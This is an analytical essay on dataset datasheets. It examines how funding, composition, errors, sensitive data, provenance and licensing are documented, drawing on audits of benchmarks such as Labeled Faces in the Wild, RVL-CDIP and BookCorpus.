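Some templates make it easier to answer the funding question fully. Google's data card template has a section on funding sources, with space for the institutions and for a summary of which grant paid for what and in which years. *Using Dataset and Model Card Templates* describes templates that the ABC Center, a research center, gives its members, with the acknowledgment of its US and Canadian government grants already filled in. Members don't have to look up the details, so they are unlikely to leave the answer blank. But a team that also has money from a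 company may keep the standard text and forget to add the company.

Even good answers tend to omit the grant number. In the example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues attribute the funding to a National Science Foundation (NSF) CAREER Award, a type of grant for early-career faculty, without giving its number. For Pang and Lee's movie reviews, they name five funders, including the NSF, Cornell University and the Sloan Foundation, and again give no numbers. The NSF has made many CAREER awards, and the number would let a reader look up who received this one and what it was for. The omission does little harm for these two datasets, but it suggests that the request for a grant number is easy to overlook, since even the people who wrote the question left the number out of both answers.

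### Funding information in papers

Rondina and colleagues took the 6% figure from download pages alone and did not check the papers that introduced the datasets. Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and many never copy the funders' names onto the download page. A missing funding entry on that page is therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding a funder.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business knowledge work, discloses funding in the paper itself. Its funding statement covers the work of one author, Ramayya Krishnan. It gives the number of an award from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and lists two sources at Carnegie Mellon University (one funded by the consulting firm Accenture) and a research gift from Tata Consultancy Services. This is more detail than either of the example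 datasheets contains.

However, the statement covers support for a researcher, while the datasheet question is about funding for the dataset. A reader can't tell how much of the researcher's support, if any, went into making the benchmark. Acknowledgments often leave this unclear because they are about the paper and the people who wrote it, so a datasheet answer about the dataset itself would still add information.

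Papers can also omit a funder, as the first versions of the FrontierMath paper did. Readers cannot distinguish such a paper from one with no outside funding. If their contract allows it, creators who cannot name their funder could at least write "We have a funder whom we cannot name", which would warn readers without identifying anyone.

Other sites may also copy a disclosure along with the data if it is on the dataset's own page. Our World in Data, which publishes charts and statistics, includes Epoch AI's sentence about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access in the metadata for its copy of the FrontierMath results. Someone who reuses those results can find the disclosure without visiting Epoch AI's site.

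It is hard to estimate how many benchmarks have a funder with a stake in the results, but ties between researchers and companies are common. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 language-processing papers, not only ones about datasets. In 27.65% of them, at least one author worked for a company or had another affiliation with one, which Bosten and Kleinberg counted as a conflict of interest. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Industry authors alone wrote 2.68% of all the papers, so most of the papers with industry ties were collaborations with people outside industry.

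Bosten and Kleinberg do not argue that these ties are bad in themselves, and they define a conflict without implying that anyone acted on it. They did not test whether the papers with industry authors reached more favorable results. Their concern is based mainly on other fields. They cite one study in which nutrition research funded entirely by industry was seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as research with no industry funding. Benchmarks might be less vulnerable than nutrition studies, because anyone with access to the test items can rerun a model and check its score. That protection is weakest for a private benchmark like FrontierMath.

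Affiliation is also a poor proxy for funding. Bosten and Kleinberg's method would count a paper by nonprofit staff and university mathematicians as free of industry ties even if OpenAI had paid for all of the work, and would count a paper by a company employee as conflicted even if a public grant had paid for the dataset.

Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although academic journals do. They suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form. For benchmark papers, the form would need to cover funding and access to the test items as well as employment. Creators would also have to agree with their funder on what they can disclose before signing a contract. Epoch AI, for example, could not have filled in such a form truthfully in November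 2024 without OpenAI's permission.

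## The composition section: what the dataset contains

The composition section is the longest in the datasheet, and Gebru and colleagues wrote most of its questions for people choosing a dataset. Creators can answer some by counting files, but others, such as those about errors and representativeness, may need a separate study.

The example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has an answer to every specific question in this section, but several answers are incomplete, one is about the wrong subject, and one conflicts with a table in the same document. The example is therefore useful for seeing both what the questions are for and how a completed answer can fail.

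### Instances and their number

Creators describe what an instance represents, what data it consists of, and how many instances there are of each type. Someone who gets the unit wrong will misjudge the size of the test. In the Labeled Faces in the Wild datasheet, an instance is a pair of images, but the next answer gives the number of single images, which is 13,233, showing 5,749 people. A program's score depends on pairs, and that many images could make more than 87 million. The datasheet gives the number of pairs only for the part of the benchmark that developers practice on, not for the part they use for final results.

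Only 1,680 people in the dataset have two or more images, so only they can appear in matched pairs, where both photographs show the same person. The other 4,069 can appear only in mismatched pairs. The benchmark can therefore test whether a program recognizes that two photographs show the same person for only 29% of the people in it.

The table that misstates the number of people as 5,649 also gives an average of 2.30 images per person, which matches the correct total of 5,749. An auditor who checks only whether the datasheet gives a number of people would accept either total as a complete answer.

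The form of the data can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that programs sort into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so anyone testing a model that needs text must choose character-recognition software to extract it. Changing only that software moved accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points, while successive generations of LayoutLM, a well-known model family for this task, differed by less than one point. If creators state that the instances are images without extracted text, readers know to check which software each team used before comparing scores.

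A stated number of instances may also differ from the number that people can download. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. The paper for one of them, TukaBench, describes 986 Hausa items, but the release has 300 because its makers have not uploaded two components. The makers of another Hausa dataset did not state its size in any of three versions of their paper. The page for a third dataset advertises 17,150 labeled tweets but has no data.

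### What the instances are a sample of

Creators also explain whether the dataset is a sample and, if so, what larger set it comes from, whether it represents that set, and how they checked. Without these answers, readers may assume that a score on the dataset applies to cases it does not represent.

In the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues answer the sampling question by acknowledging that the dataset does not contain all possible instances. They then repeat, word for word, their answer to the question about relationships between instances. They do not name the larger set or address whether the sample is representative. They cover both points later, in the collection section, where they explain that the photographs are a sample of news pictures on the web and that many groups have few instances. A reader who looks up only the sampling answer will miss this.

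The equivalent answer for Pang and Lee's movie reviews is more misleading. Gebru and colleagues write that the dataset is "(presumably)" meant to be a random sample of reviews from an internet newsgroup, and that nobody tested how representative it is. But according to later answers, Pang and Lee discarded every review that had a middling star rating or no clear one. They also kept at most 20 positive and 20 negative reviews by any one author. Strong opinions are probably easier to classify than mixed ones, so a program that classifies 90% of these reviews correctly would likely do worse on the newsgroup as a whole.

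A model trained on an unusual sample can be much less accurate on other data. The pages in RVL-CDIP all come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. When Larson and Leach tested models trained on these pages on documents from other sources, models that used only the image lost as much as 28 points of accuracy, while those that used the text lost only 3 to 4. The effect of a narrow sample therefore depends on the model as well as on the data.

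### Labels, missing values and links between instances

A label is the answer that a program has to predict. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild lists the label for each image as the name of the person in it. That is accurate for the image files, but the datasheet omits the labels for pair matching, in which the program predicts whether two images show the "same person" or "different people".

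Readers also need to know how the creators defined each label, or they may treat one team's judgment as fact. RVL-CDIP's creators acknowledged that its categories were "not perfectly distinct" but did not publish definitions. For about ten years, nobody could establish whether a borderline page was mislabeled, because there was no standard to check against. Larson and Leach had to write criteria for all 16 categories before they could count errors.

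The question about missing values covers what is absent from individual instances and why. Suppose a dataset of patient records has blanks for a blood test that doctors ordered only for patients who looked ill. A blank then suggests that the patient seemed healthy, and a user who replaces the blanks with the average result will make healthy patients look sicker than they were. Creators should also explain how they marked missing values. If they used zero for "not measured", a user who doesn't know this could train a model that treats the zeros as real blood pressure readings.

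This question excludes information that the creators removed on purpose, which can matter just as much. Onuoha and colleagues discuss AfriSenti, a collection of tweets labeled as positive, negative or neutral, whose creators deleted offensive content during collection. Other researchers have since reused it for AI safety work, where the offensive tweets would have been the most useful. The creators of such a dataset could truthfully answer that nothing is missing from its instances, and readers would have to find the deletion in the preprocessing section.

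Links between instances affect how much evidence a score provides. A hundred questions about one passage are a weaker test of reading than a hundred questions about different passages, because a model that misunderstands the one passage may get many of them wrong. According to the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, some people appear in several pairs. A later answer in the datasheet also discloses very similar pictures of celebrities, apparently taken by different photographers at almost the same moment. A matched pair of such pictures would be unusually easy.

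Instances can also be linked across datasets, which the datasheet's question about relationships does not cover. Onuoha and colleagues traced one pool of Swahili tweets through four datasets with different names and labels. A developer whose model does well on two of these datasets might reasonably treat the results as independent, even though the two tests partly overlap.

### Recommended splits

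Many datasets are divided into one part for training models and another for testing them. Creators should describe any recommended split and explain their reasons for it. Otherwise, two teams may divide the data differently and get scores that aren't comparable, or a team may adjust its model on the test data and overstate how well the model works.

The fullest composition answer in the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild explains how developers use the two parts of the data, View 1 and View 2. They can try out ideas on View 1 as often as they like, but they use View 2 only for the final result. View 2 has ten subsets. Developers train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on each subset once. They then report the mean of the ten accuracies and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ten accuracies divided by the square root of ten. If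 the standard deviation is 1.6 points, for example, the standard error is about 0.5, and a lead of 0.3 points over another program could easily be due to chance.

The answer also describes two training settings. In the restricted setting, developers know only whether each training pair shows the same person. In the unrestricted setting, they also know the names and can use them to form many more pairs. Gebru and colleagues ask developers to report which setting they used, since a higher score might just reflect more training data. Gebru and colleagues also disclose that the two views share some data, which could slightly bias the results.

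### Errors, noise and duplicates

For Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues link to a list of known errors, including a few pairs wrongly labeled as matched. They add that some names may be wrong because the original news captions were wrong. With this answer, a user can correct the known errors and knows where to look for others.

Larson and Leach found much bigger problems when they reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. About 10.5% of the pages had the wrong label. Of the test pages, 35.2% had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could do well on them partly through memorization.

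The best published accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%, which is surprising given its label error rate of 10.5%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, a model that disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of pages must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 9.3%, so it can be right on at most 90.7%. Duplicates with the same wrong label could explain some of this, and so could consistent labeling mistakes that a model can learn. The calculation relies on Larson and Leach's criteria, and the dataset's original makers might have defended some of the labels that they count as errors.

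Larson and Leach also found identification codes from the lawsuits on 92% of the pages. A program using only features of these codes sorted the pages with 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 equally common categories. A strong model lost 11 points when they removed the codes. The codes are part of the documents, so a dataset's creator might not think to list them as noise, but they let a model get the right answer without recognizing the type of document.

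After Larson and Leach corrected all the problems they had identified, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before, probably because correct labels helped the models more than removing the duplicates and codes hurt them. A user who knew only that RVL-CDIP had "some errors" could not have predicted whether correcting them would raise or lower scores.

### Outside resources

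Some datasets contain links instead of content. A benchmark might consist of the addresses of 10,000 social media posts, and each user of the benchmark has to download the posts themselves. As people delete their posts, later users get a smaller test, and if offensive posts are more likely to be deleted, they also make up a smaller share of it. Scores from different years would then not be comparable, even though the benchmark's name and official size are unchanged. A full answer to the datasheet question about outside resources would include a warning about this and a link to an archived copy, if there is one.

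The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild answers the question about external resources with only "The dataset is self-contained". This is adequate because the images come with the dataset and the rest of the question applies only to datasets that rely on external resources.

### Confidential and offensive content

Confidential data includes medical records, legal advice and private messages. A user who does not know that a dataset contains such data might disclose it to an outside company by uploading it to that company's model for testing. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues answer that none of the data is confidential because it all came from public news sources.

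The question about offensive content covers anything that might insult, threaten or upset someone who views it. The answer helps a teacher decide whether to give a dataset to students, and lets an employer warn the people who will check its labels. It also helps a developer who wants to train a chatbot on the data without having it imitate offensive content. The answer for the movie reviews says that some may contain moderately offensive language, but that this is probably not the norm. This is an expectation rather than a count, but it is enough for most purposes.

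### Data about people

The last three specific questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. They cover subgroups, whether anyone could identify individuals, and sensitive information.

Creators should explain how they identified each subgroup and how the data is distributed among the subgroups. Gebru and colleagues take their figures for Labeled Faces in the Wild from a 2014 study, in which three crowd workers labeled each image. The race and gender categories reflect how the people looked to these workers.

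| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Male | 77.5% |
| Female | 22.5% |
| White | 83.5% |
| Black | 8.47% |
| Asian | 8.03% |
| Aged 0–20 | 1.57% |
| Aged 21–40 | 31.63% |
| Aged 41–60 | 45.58% |
| Over 60 | 21.2% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program works for groups that make up such small shares of the test. Suppose a program is right about 89% of pairs showing Black people and 99% of all other pairs. If pairs showing Black people make up 8.47% of the test, the program's overall accuracy is 98.15%, less than one point below the 99% it would reach if it worked equally well for everyone. The effect is even smaller for young people. A program that was 99% accurate on adults and only 50% accurate on people under 21 would still score 98.2% if people under 21 appeared in 1.57% of the pairs.

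A separate score for each group would reveal the problem, but scores for small groups are unreliable. In a test of 1,000 pairs, only about 16 would show young people, so each mistake would change the group's score by about six points.

The datasheet's text describes the percentages as a distribution of images, but its table labels them as shares of subjects. The 77.5% male figure could therefore mean about 4,455 men and boys, or about 10,256 images of males, in which case the number of different men and boys could be much lower than the number of images because some people appear many times. The text also lists the youngest age group as 0–10 and skips ages 11 to 20, while the table has 0–20.

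The identifiability question covers indirect identification as well as identification by name. Removing the names from a set of patient records may not protect someone who is the only 90-year-old in a small town, so a dataset without names is not necessarily anonymous. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, people can be identified directly because each image comes with the person's name.

The question about sensitive data lists examples including racial origin, religious beliefs, health data, biometric data and criminal history. Gebru and colleagues answer that Labeled Faces in the Wild "does not contain confidential information" because all of it came from news stories. This answers the confidentiality question again, but public information can still be sensitive, as when a newspaper reports someone's criminal conviction. The answer should probably have been yes, since the dataset links names to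 faces for face recognition, and the later study added labels for race.

The answer for the movie reviews has a similar weakness. It usefully discloses that the raw data contains names and email addresses, but adds that these were already public.

Documents that are already public can still contain sensitive personal data. The pages in RVL-CDIP were public because of the tobacco lawsuits, yet Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced the personal details with realistic invented ones and tested a classifier on 445 resumes before and after, and none of its predictions changed. At least for resumes, then, the benchmark could have served its purpose without exposing anyone's personal data, and a team that had looked for sensitive data before release could have made the same replacement.

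### How often creators answer

Rondina and colleagues also looked for most of this information on the 100 dataset pages they checked.

| Information | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of instances | 92% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| Number of instances | 90% | 92% | 72% | 100% | 96% |
| Missing values | 50% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Recommended splits | 31% | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
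| Errors, noise or duplicates | 13% | 0% | 16% | 8% | 28% |
| Confidentiality | 4% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Offensive content or biases | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Identifiability or subgroups* | 15% | 50% | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Sensitive data* | 3% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Only datasets about people.

Built-in form fields help explain the high rates for creators' names, and their effect is even clearer for composition. Every OpenML page had information about missing values, and no Hugging Face page did. The pattern reversed for recommended splits, which appeared on 92% of Hugging Face pages and 12% or less of pages on the other sites. The forms are the more likely cause, since dataset creators on one site are unlikely to be so much more careful about missing values and so much less careful about splits.

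The kind of data probably contributes as well. Many of the Hugging Face datasets were language benchmarks, which usually come with a test set, while OpenML and UCI mostly had tables of numbers and categories, where missing values are a common concern. But neither explanation is very reassuring about errors, which can occur in any kind of data. None of the 25 Hugging Face pages, which included those for widely used benchmarks such as GLUE and SQuAD, mentioned errors, noise or duplicates.

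A missing answer about problems may mean that there were none. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023), in *Appendices for the Paper*, caution that where a site has no field for a problem, creators may mention it only if their dataset has it. The 13% figure therefore does not imply that the other 87% of creators concealed errors. But a reader can't tell whether a creator checked and found nothing or never checked. A sentence such as "We reviewed 500 random labels and found no errors" would make this clear.

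The rates also combine some questions that the datasheet keeps separate. Rondina and colleagues explain that "description of instances" covers four datasheet questions, including those about links between instances and about outside resources. A page could meet this requirement without mentioning either, so the 92% does not show how often creators disclose them. The study used the questions about labels and sampling to classify the datasets and has no completion rates for them.

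The figures for data about people are based on only about 40 datasets, so the 15% is six datasets and the 3% is one. Rondina and colleagues also defined such data more narrowly than the datasheet's designers recommend. They excluded newspaper articles, Wikipedia text and school exams. Under the broader definition, these questions would have applied to many more of the language benchmarks on Hugging Face.

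### Totals and averages that hide variation

A complete and accurate composition answer can still mislead when one description covers parts of very different quality. Onuoha and colleagues therefore assessed each language in a dataset separately. They examined 25 language portions, which they call slices, from 20 datasets and one study that retested an existing dataset.

Their clearest example is UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset in ten African languages. Its policy documents and conversations were generated in English and machine-translated, and the translations were scored automatically, with 70 as the minimum acceptable score. Hausa and Swahili were treated identically, with one native speaker checking 20 samples in each language. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, but the Hausa ones scored 66.37 and were released despite falling below the minimum. Hausa conversations scored 93.31,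 so the problem was specific to the policy documents.

A description of UbuntuGuard as "policies and conversations in ten African languages, all translated and checked in the same way" would be accurate, but it would give a developer no reason to treat the Hausa policies with more caution than the Swahili ones. To find the difference, a reader would have to look up the scores for each language in the paper.

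The reliability of labels can vary just as much. AfriHate, a collection of tweets labeled for hate speech and abuse, has an agreement score of 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili, where 1 means the labelers always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict. The Swahili labels are less reliable even though the Swahili portion is more than three times as large, with 21,092 tweets to 6,644.

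Only 6 of the 25 slices had a published agreement score for that language. In at least one dataset, the makers had a good reason to omit it. Measuring agreement requires several people to read the same abusive messages, and the makers wanted to limit that exposure. Readers still cannot tell how reliable those labels are, but they can at least see from the explanation that the makers considered the question.

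The same problem can arise among the categories of a single-language benchmark. RVL-CDIP has almost the same number of pages in each of its 16 categories, but Larson and Leach found that the share of wrong labels ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. If those rates hold in the test set, about 38 of its 2,537 resumes have the wrong label, compared with about 770 of its 2,464 letters. A company that relied on the average error rate of 10.5% would be too cautious about using the benchmark to choose software for sorting resumes, and not nearly cautious enough about using it for letters.

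The datasheet's questions do little to reveal such differences. Creators should give the number of instances of each type and describe subgroups of people, but no question prompts them to report errors or label quality separately for each language or category. They could add a table with one row per language or category, giving its size, how they checked it and the error rate they found. The UbuntuGuard and AfriHate teams had already calculated some of these figures.

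## Provenance: where the data came from and what was done to it

A benchmark's provenance can change what its scores mean. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for programs that classify time series (sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or electricity use). Three of the datasets contain recordings from 52 pigs. The original researchers wanted to know whether measurements such as airway pressure could reveal bleeding before it became critical. In the archive, however, the task is to identify which pig produced each recording, so a hospital seeking a bleeding detector would learn very little from a program's score.

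Swelam and colleagues found that 52 of the 128 datasets have an artificial task with no real prediction problem behind it. In 41 datasets, the test set was not independent of the training set. For example, 67 of the 180 test instances in the PowerCons dataset also appear in its training set, so a program can get them right by memorizing them. 65 datasets lack the details about people or recording sessions needed to check for overlap, so the true number of flawed datasets could be higher.

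### The provenance questions

By a fairly generous count, 18 of the datasheet's 57 questions are about provenance. The table lists them in the order a reader would trace the data.

| Step | What creators should explain | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | What larger set the instances come from, which outside resources the dataset relies on, and whether data about people came from them directly | Composition, collection |
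| Acquisition | Whether the data was directly observable, reported by people or inferred from other data, what tools the creators used, and how they chose the sample | Collection |
| Workers and pay | Who collected the data and what they earned | Collection |
| Dates | When the creators collected the data, and when the data itself came into existence | Collection |
| Ethics and consent | Whether anyone reviewed the ethics or analyzed the impact on the people in the data, and whether those people knew, consented and could later withdraw | Collection |
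| Filtering and labeling | What the creators removed, changed or labeled, and whether the raw data and the software are available | Preprocessing |
| License | The terms of use for the dataset, and any restrictions that third parties have placed on its contents | Distribution |

A dataset can be assembled years after its contents were written. A team might build a benchmark in 2026 from web pages written in 2015. A reader who knows only the 2026 date could assume that the questions are new, when many models may already have been trained on the pages.

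The list also lets creators describe their labeling in detail without saying who did it, because the question about workers and pay covers data collection and the one about labeling covers only what the creators did. In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that recording labelers' native language or socioeconomic status may be valuable for language datasets, but no question covers this.

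The same draft contains nearly all of these questions, yet it states that datasheets are not "intended for data provenance or version tracking". "Provenance" here probably has a narrower, more technical meaning. *SetGo* (2026), for example, describes a tool for preparing scientific datasets that does this kind of tracking. The tool records every data file with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), every processing step with its inputs and outputs, and the person or system responsible, so that someone could trace a file back through each step.

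A datasheet summarizes a whole dataset in prose, so it is unsuitable for tracking individual files. But it can include things that a technical record might leave out. A log might show that a script deleted 4,000 files, but not why it deleted them or whether the people in the remaining files had agreed to take part. Gebru and colleagues dropped the sentence about provenance from the 2021 version of "Datasheets for Datasets", although the limitation remains.

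### The source chain of Labeled Faces in the Wild

The example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has a detailed answer about processing. Together with the collection answers, it lets a reader trace a photograph from a news site to the benchmark:

1. News sites published the photograph with a caption.
2. Tamara Berg at Berkeley gathered photographs and captions with software that searched news articles, and put them in an earlier dataset called Faces in the Wild.
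3. The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild ran a standard program, the Viola-Jones detector, to find the faces.
4. A person checked the results, and removed anything that was not a face and any face they could not name.
5. The creators removed most of the duplicates, meaning images that came from the same original photograph.
6. They named each person from the caption and tried to merge variants such as "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara".
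7. They cropped the image around the face and resized it to 250 by 250 pixels.
8. They drew people and images at random to form the pairs for training and testing.

Several of these steps affect what the benchmark tests. The third limits it to faces that one particular program could find. Gebru and colleagues note that this left few side views and few faces seen from above or below, and that the detector's errors may also vary systematically with race, gender or age. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a program can recognize people in footage from a ceiling camera, even though the photographs come from "the wild". The fourth step probably removed many bystanders, since news captions rarely name them.

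In the last step, the creators formed each mismatched pair by choosing two different people at random, which makes part of the test easier. If 77.5% of the people in the dataset are male, about 35% of these pairs (2 × 0.775 × 0.225) show one male and one female. A program could reject most of those by recognizing gender alone. Someone choosing software to tell apart two men of similar age would need a harder test.

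Most of the other provenance answers are much thinner.

| Subject | Answer in the datasheet |
|---|---|
| Workers and pay | Mentions only the crowd workers who labeled age, race and gender for a later study, without their pay |
| Dates of collection | Blank |
| Ethical review | "Unknown" |
| Notifying the people pictured | "Unknown" |
| Consent | No, because the images and captions were already public |
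| A way to withdraw consent | No |
| Impact analysis | "Unknown" |
| Raw data | Saved, but with no link |
| License | None; the newspapers own the copyright |
| Third-party restrictions | None |

Two of these answers conflict with others. Gebru and colleagues answer "Unknown" to the question about notification, but in their answer about withdrawing consent they write that nobody explicitly informed the people pictured. They also report no third-party restrictions on the data, right after saying that newspapers own the copyright. Copyright normally restricts copying, so someone who read only the answer about restrictions might conclude that anyone can republish the photographs.

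None of the "Unknown" answers comes with a reason. In the 2021 version, which keeps only the datasheet for Pang and Lee's movie reviews, Gebru and colleagues describe some answers as unknown to the datasheet's authors, explaining that they had not made the dataset and could not find the information in its documentation. This wording is more useful because it allows that the creators might know. But Gebru and colleagues thank a creator of each dataset for feedback in the acknowledgments, so it is unclear whether the creators no longer knew the answers or nobody asked them.

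### What outsiders found in BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of books that developers have used to train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT. It is probably the best example of what people can and cannot learn about a dataset's provenance years after its release. Its creators, a team from the University of Toronto and MIT, published six summary statistics and a short description, which said that the 11,038 free books were "from the web" and by "yet unpublished authors" but did not name the website.

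Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a full datasheet for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. By then the dataset's creators had stopped distributing it. Bandy and Vincent obtained the files from the creators' website through a security flaw, which they then reported.

The files contained only 7,185 different books, so about 35% of the advertised total were repeats. Of these, 2,930 books appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. Ninety-eight files were empty. The creators had included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, which suggests that many had lost part of their text.

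The books in BookCorpus came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks, so the writers were self-published rather than unpublished. Many had set conditions on the use of their work. One notice prohibiting redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times, and a similar one 109 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that, at least on a plain reading, distributing the dataset violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books. They leave the legal question to copyright experts, since courts have accepted some comparable copying as fair use.

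The authors had not agreed to have their books used as training data, and probably had no way to withdraw them. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current Smashwords listings and found that 323 were no longer free. Buying those 323 books would have cost $930.18 in total in April 2021, but anyone with a copy of BookCorpus still had their full text.

Knowing the source also helps explain the content. Romance novels are common on Smashwords and even more common in BookCorpus, and some contain explicit material. A developer who knew only that the dataset contained "free books" might train a customer-service chatbot on it without expecting explicit material.

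Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to the questions about who collected the books, when they did so, what they were paid, and whether they saved the raw data. They judged an ethical review unlikely because the creators' paper does not mention one. Outsiders can find duplicates and copyright notices by examining the files, but answering these other questions requires the creators' records or memories. Bandy and Vincent also could not confirm that their files were the version developers had used to train BERT.

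Bandy and Vincent added several questions, including who wrote the books and why. The datasheet's question about creators covers only the people who assembled a dataset. For BookCorpus, that was a team of up to seven researchers, while thousands of authors wrote the text. Bandy and Vincent estimate about 3,490 authors, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. With the correct number, the estimate is about 3,210. The mistake makes little practical difference, but it is another error that survived in a published datasheet.

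A later edit to BookCorpus's dataset card on Hugging Face added the number of unique books and the evidence of duplicates. Earlier users would have had to discover the duplicates themselves.

### How often creators document each step

In their study of 100 popular dataset pages, Rondina and colleagues found the lowest completion rates in the sections on collection and processing.

| Information | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
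|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the creators acquired the data | 53% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| Who collected it, and their pay | 8% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Time frame of collection | 19% | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| Ethical review | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consent* | 5% | 25% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labeling | 39% | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| Who did this work, and their pay | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
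| License and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

*Only datasets about people.

These pages included a license about four times as often as the dates of collection, partly because some sites have a built-in field for licenses. Rondina and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face's rate for the people who processed the data is relatively high because tags on its dataset cards give some indication of who did the work. The tags are unlikely to include what those people earned, so the 44% probably overstates how much a reader can learn.

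The documentation covers consent for two of the 38 datasets about people (5%). Many of the other 36 probably came from sources where nobody asked for consent, and their creators could have said so in one sentence.

Peer-reviewed papers usually contain more detail, but Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) found in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* that the amount depends heavily on how the creators got their data. They reviewed 238 papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, about half of which came with a datasheet. In 136 of the 238 papers (57%), the creators reused existing data, usually from public sources, and their descriptions were often hard to interpret. "Collecting" could mean downloading a finished file or copying thousands of web pages and cleaning up the text. Many also left out how they had filtered the data or what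 criteria they used to select items by hand. Wu and colleagues do not give a figure for how many papers had unclear filtering.

In the 72 papers where creators gathered new data, they generally described their equipment and methods at length, since people who design a collection process know its details. People who reuse someone else's data may never have had that information, and if they don't look for it, their users will have even less.

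Crowd workers labeled data for 41 of the papers, and 13 of those papers did not name the platform used to recruit the workers. Without the platform's name, a reader cannot look up its rules on pay or working conditions, or find out what kind of people use it.

### Consent and the method of collection

Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, examined whether documentation of consent and other ethical matters varies with how creators obtained their data. They assessed 114 datasets containing human voices, including speech recordings and videos. They read papers and websites as well as datasheets, so they had more chances to find an answer than Rondina and colleagues, who checked only download pages.

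TEDI is a list of 143 indicators, each a question about a dataset's documentation, such as whether it mentions that the people recorded gave consent. For this study, Hutiri and colleagues scored broader categories, and a dataset passed a category if its documentation met any one of the indicators in it. Consent, for example, had nine indicators. They acknowledge that this gives the most optimistic view of the documentation. A pass also shows only that the creators mentioned the subject, not that they handled it well.

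Even with this lenient scoring, information about consent and privacy was largely absent for datasets that creators had scraped from the web or derived from existing datasets. It was more common when creators recorded people directly or recruited contributors online. Scraping and derivation were also the most common methods, supplying the main data for 30% and 25% of the datasets, compared with 23% for direct collection and 11% for crowdsourcing.

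The most likely explanation is that researchers who record people in a laboratory have to speak to them anyway and can ask for consent, whereas researchers who download 50,000 videos have no contact with the people in them. In most scraped datasets, missing documentation is therefore probably a sign that the researchers did not get consent, although Hutiri and colleagues treat it only as missing information.

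Creators scrape partly to get larger datasets. Most of the speech datasets with up to 10 hours of recordings were collected directly, while scraping was the main source above 1,000 hours. Common Voice is an important exception, with more than 30,000 hours of speech from volunteers, but few teams could organize volunteers on that scale.

Most of the voice datasets passed the provenance category, but that result isn't directly comparable with the low rates on dataset pages. A voice dataset could pass by documenting a small part of its history, whereas Rondina and colleagues looked for dates, workers and processing separately.

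### Licenses that change along the way

Dataset pages include a license more often than any other provenance information, but it may be the wrong license. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, checked for this in an audit of 1,858 datasets from 44 collections (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). These datasets are used to fine-tune language models, which means training them further on tasks such as following instructions. The group excluded datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU, so its results apply to training data.

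The auditors looked for a license that the creators had given to the data itself, and compared it with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers With Code. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no license listed. After the auditors traced each dataset back to its creators, the share without a license fell to about 31%. Of the 1,289 datasets with no license listed on Hugging Face, 894 had one from their creators.

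*A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, the published version, reports error rates of more than 50%. The earlier version includes detailed counts for Hugging Face, which listed a license for 569 of the datasets. The auditors disagreed with the listed category in 309 cases (54%). In 175 of these, they found no license for the data. In another 122, Hugging Face listed commercial use as allowed when the creators had prohibited it. These 122 cases are the most worrying, because a company could check the page carefully and still break the creators' terms.

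Longpre and colleagues think contributors often mistook the license for a project's code for a license for its data. They also describe Hugging Face's license information as too permissive for 27% of the datasets. This figure includes 217 datasets with no license on the page, which a cautious company would probably have avoided using.

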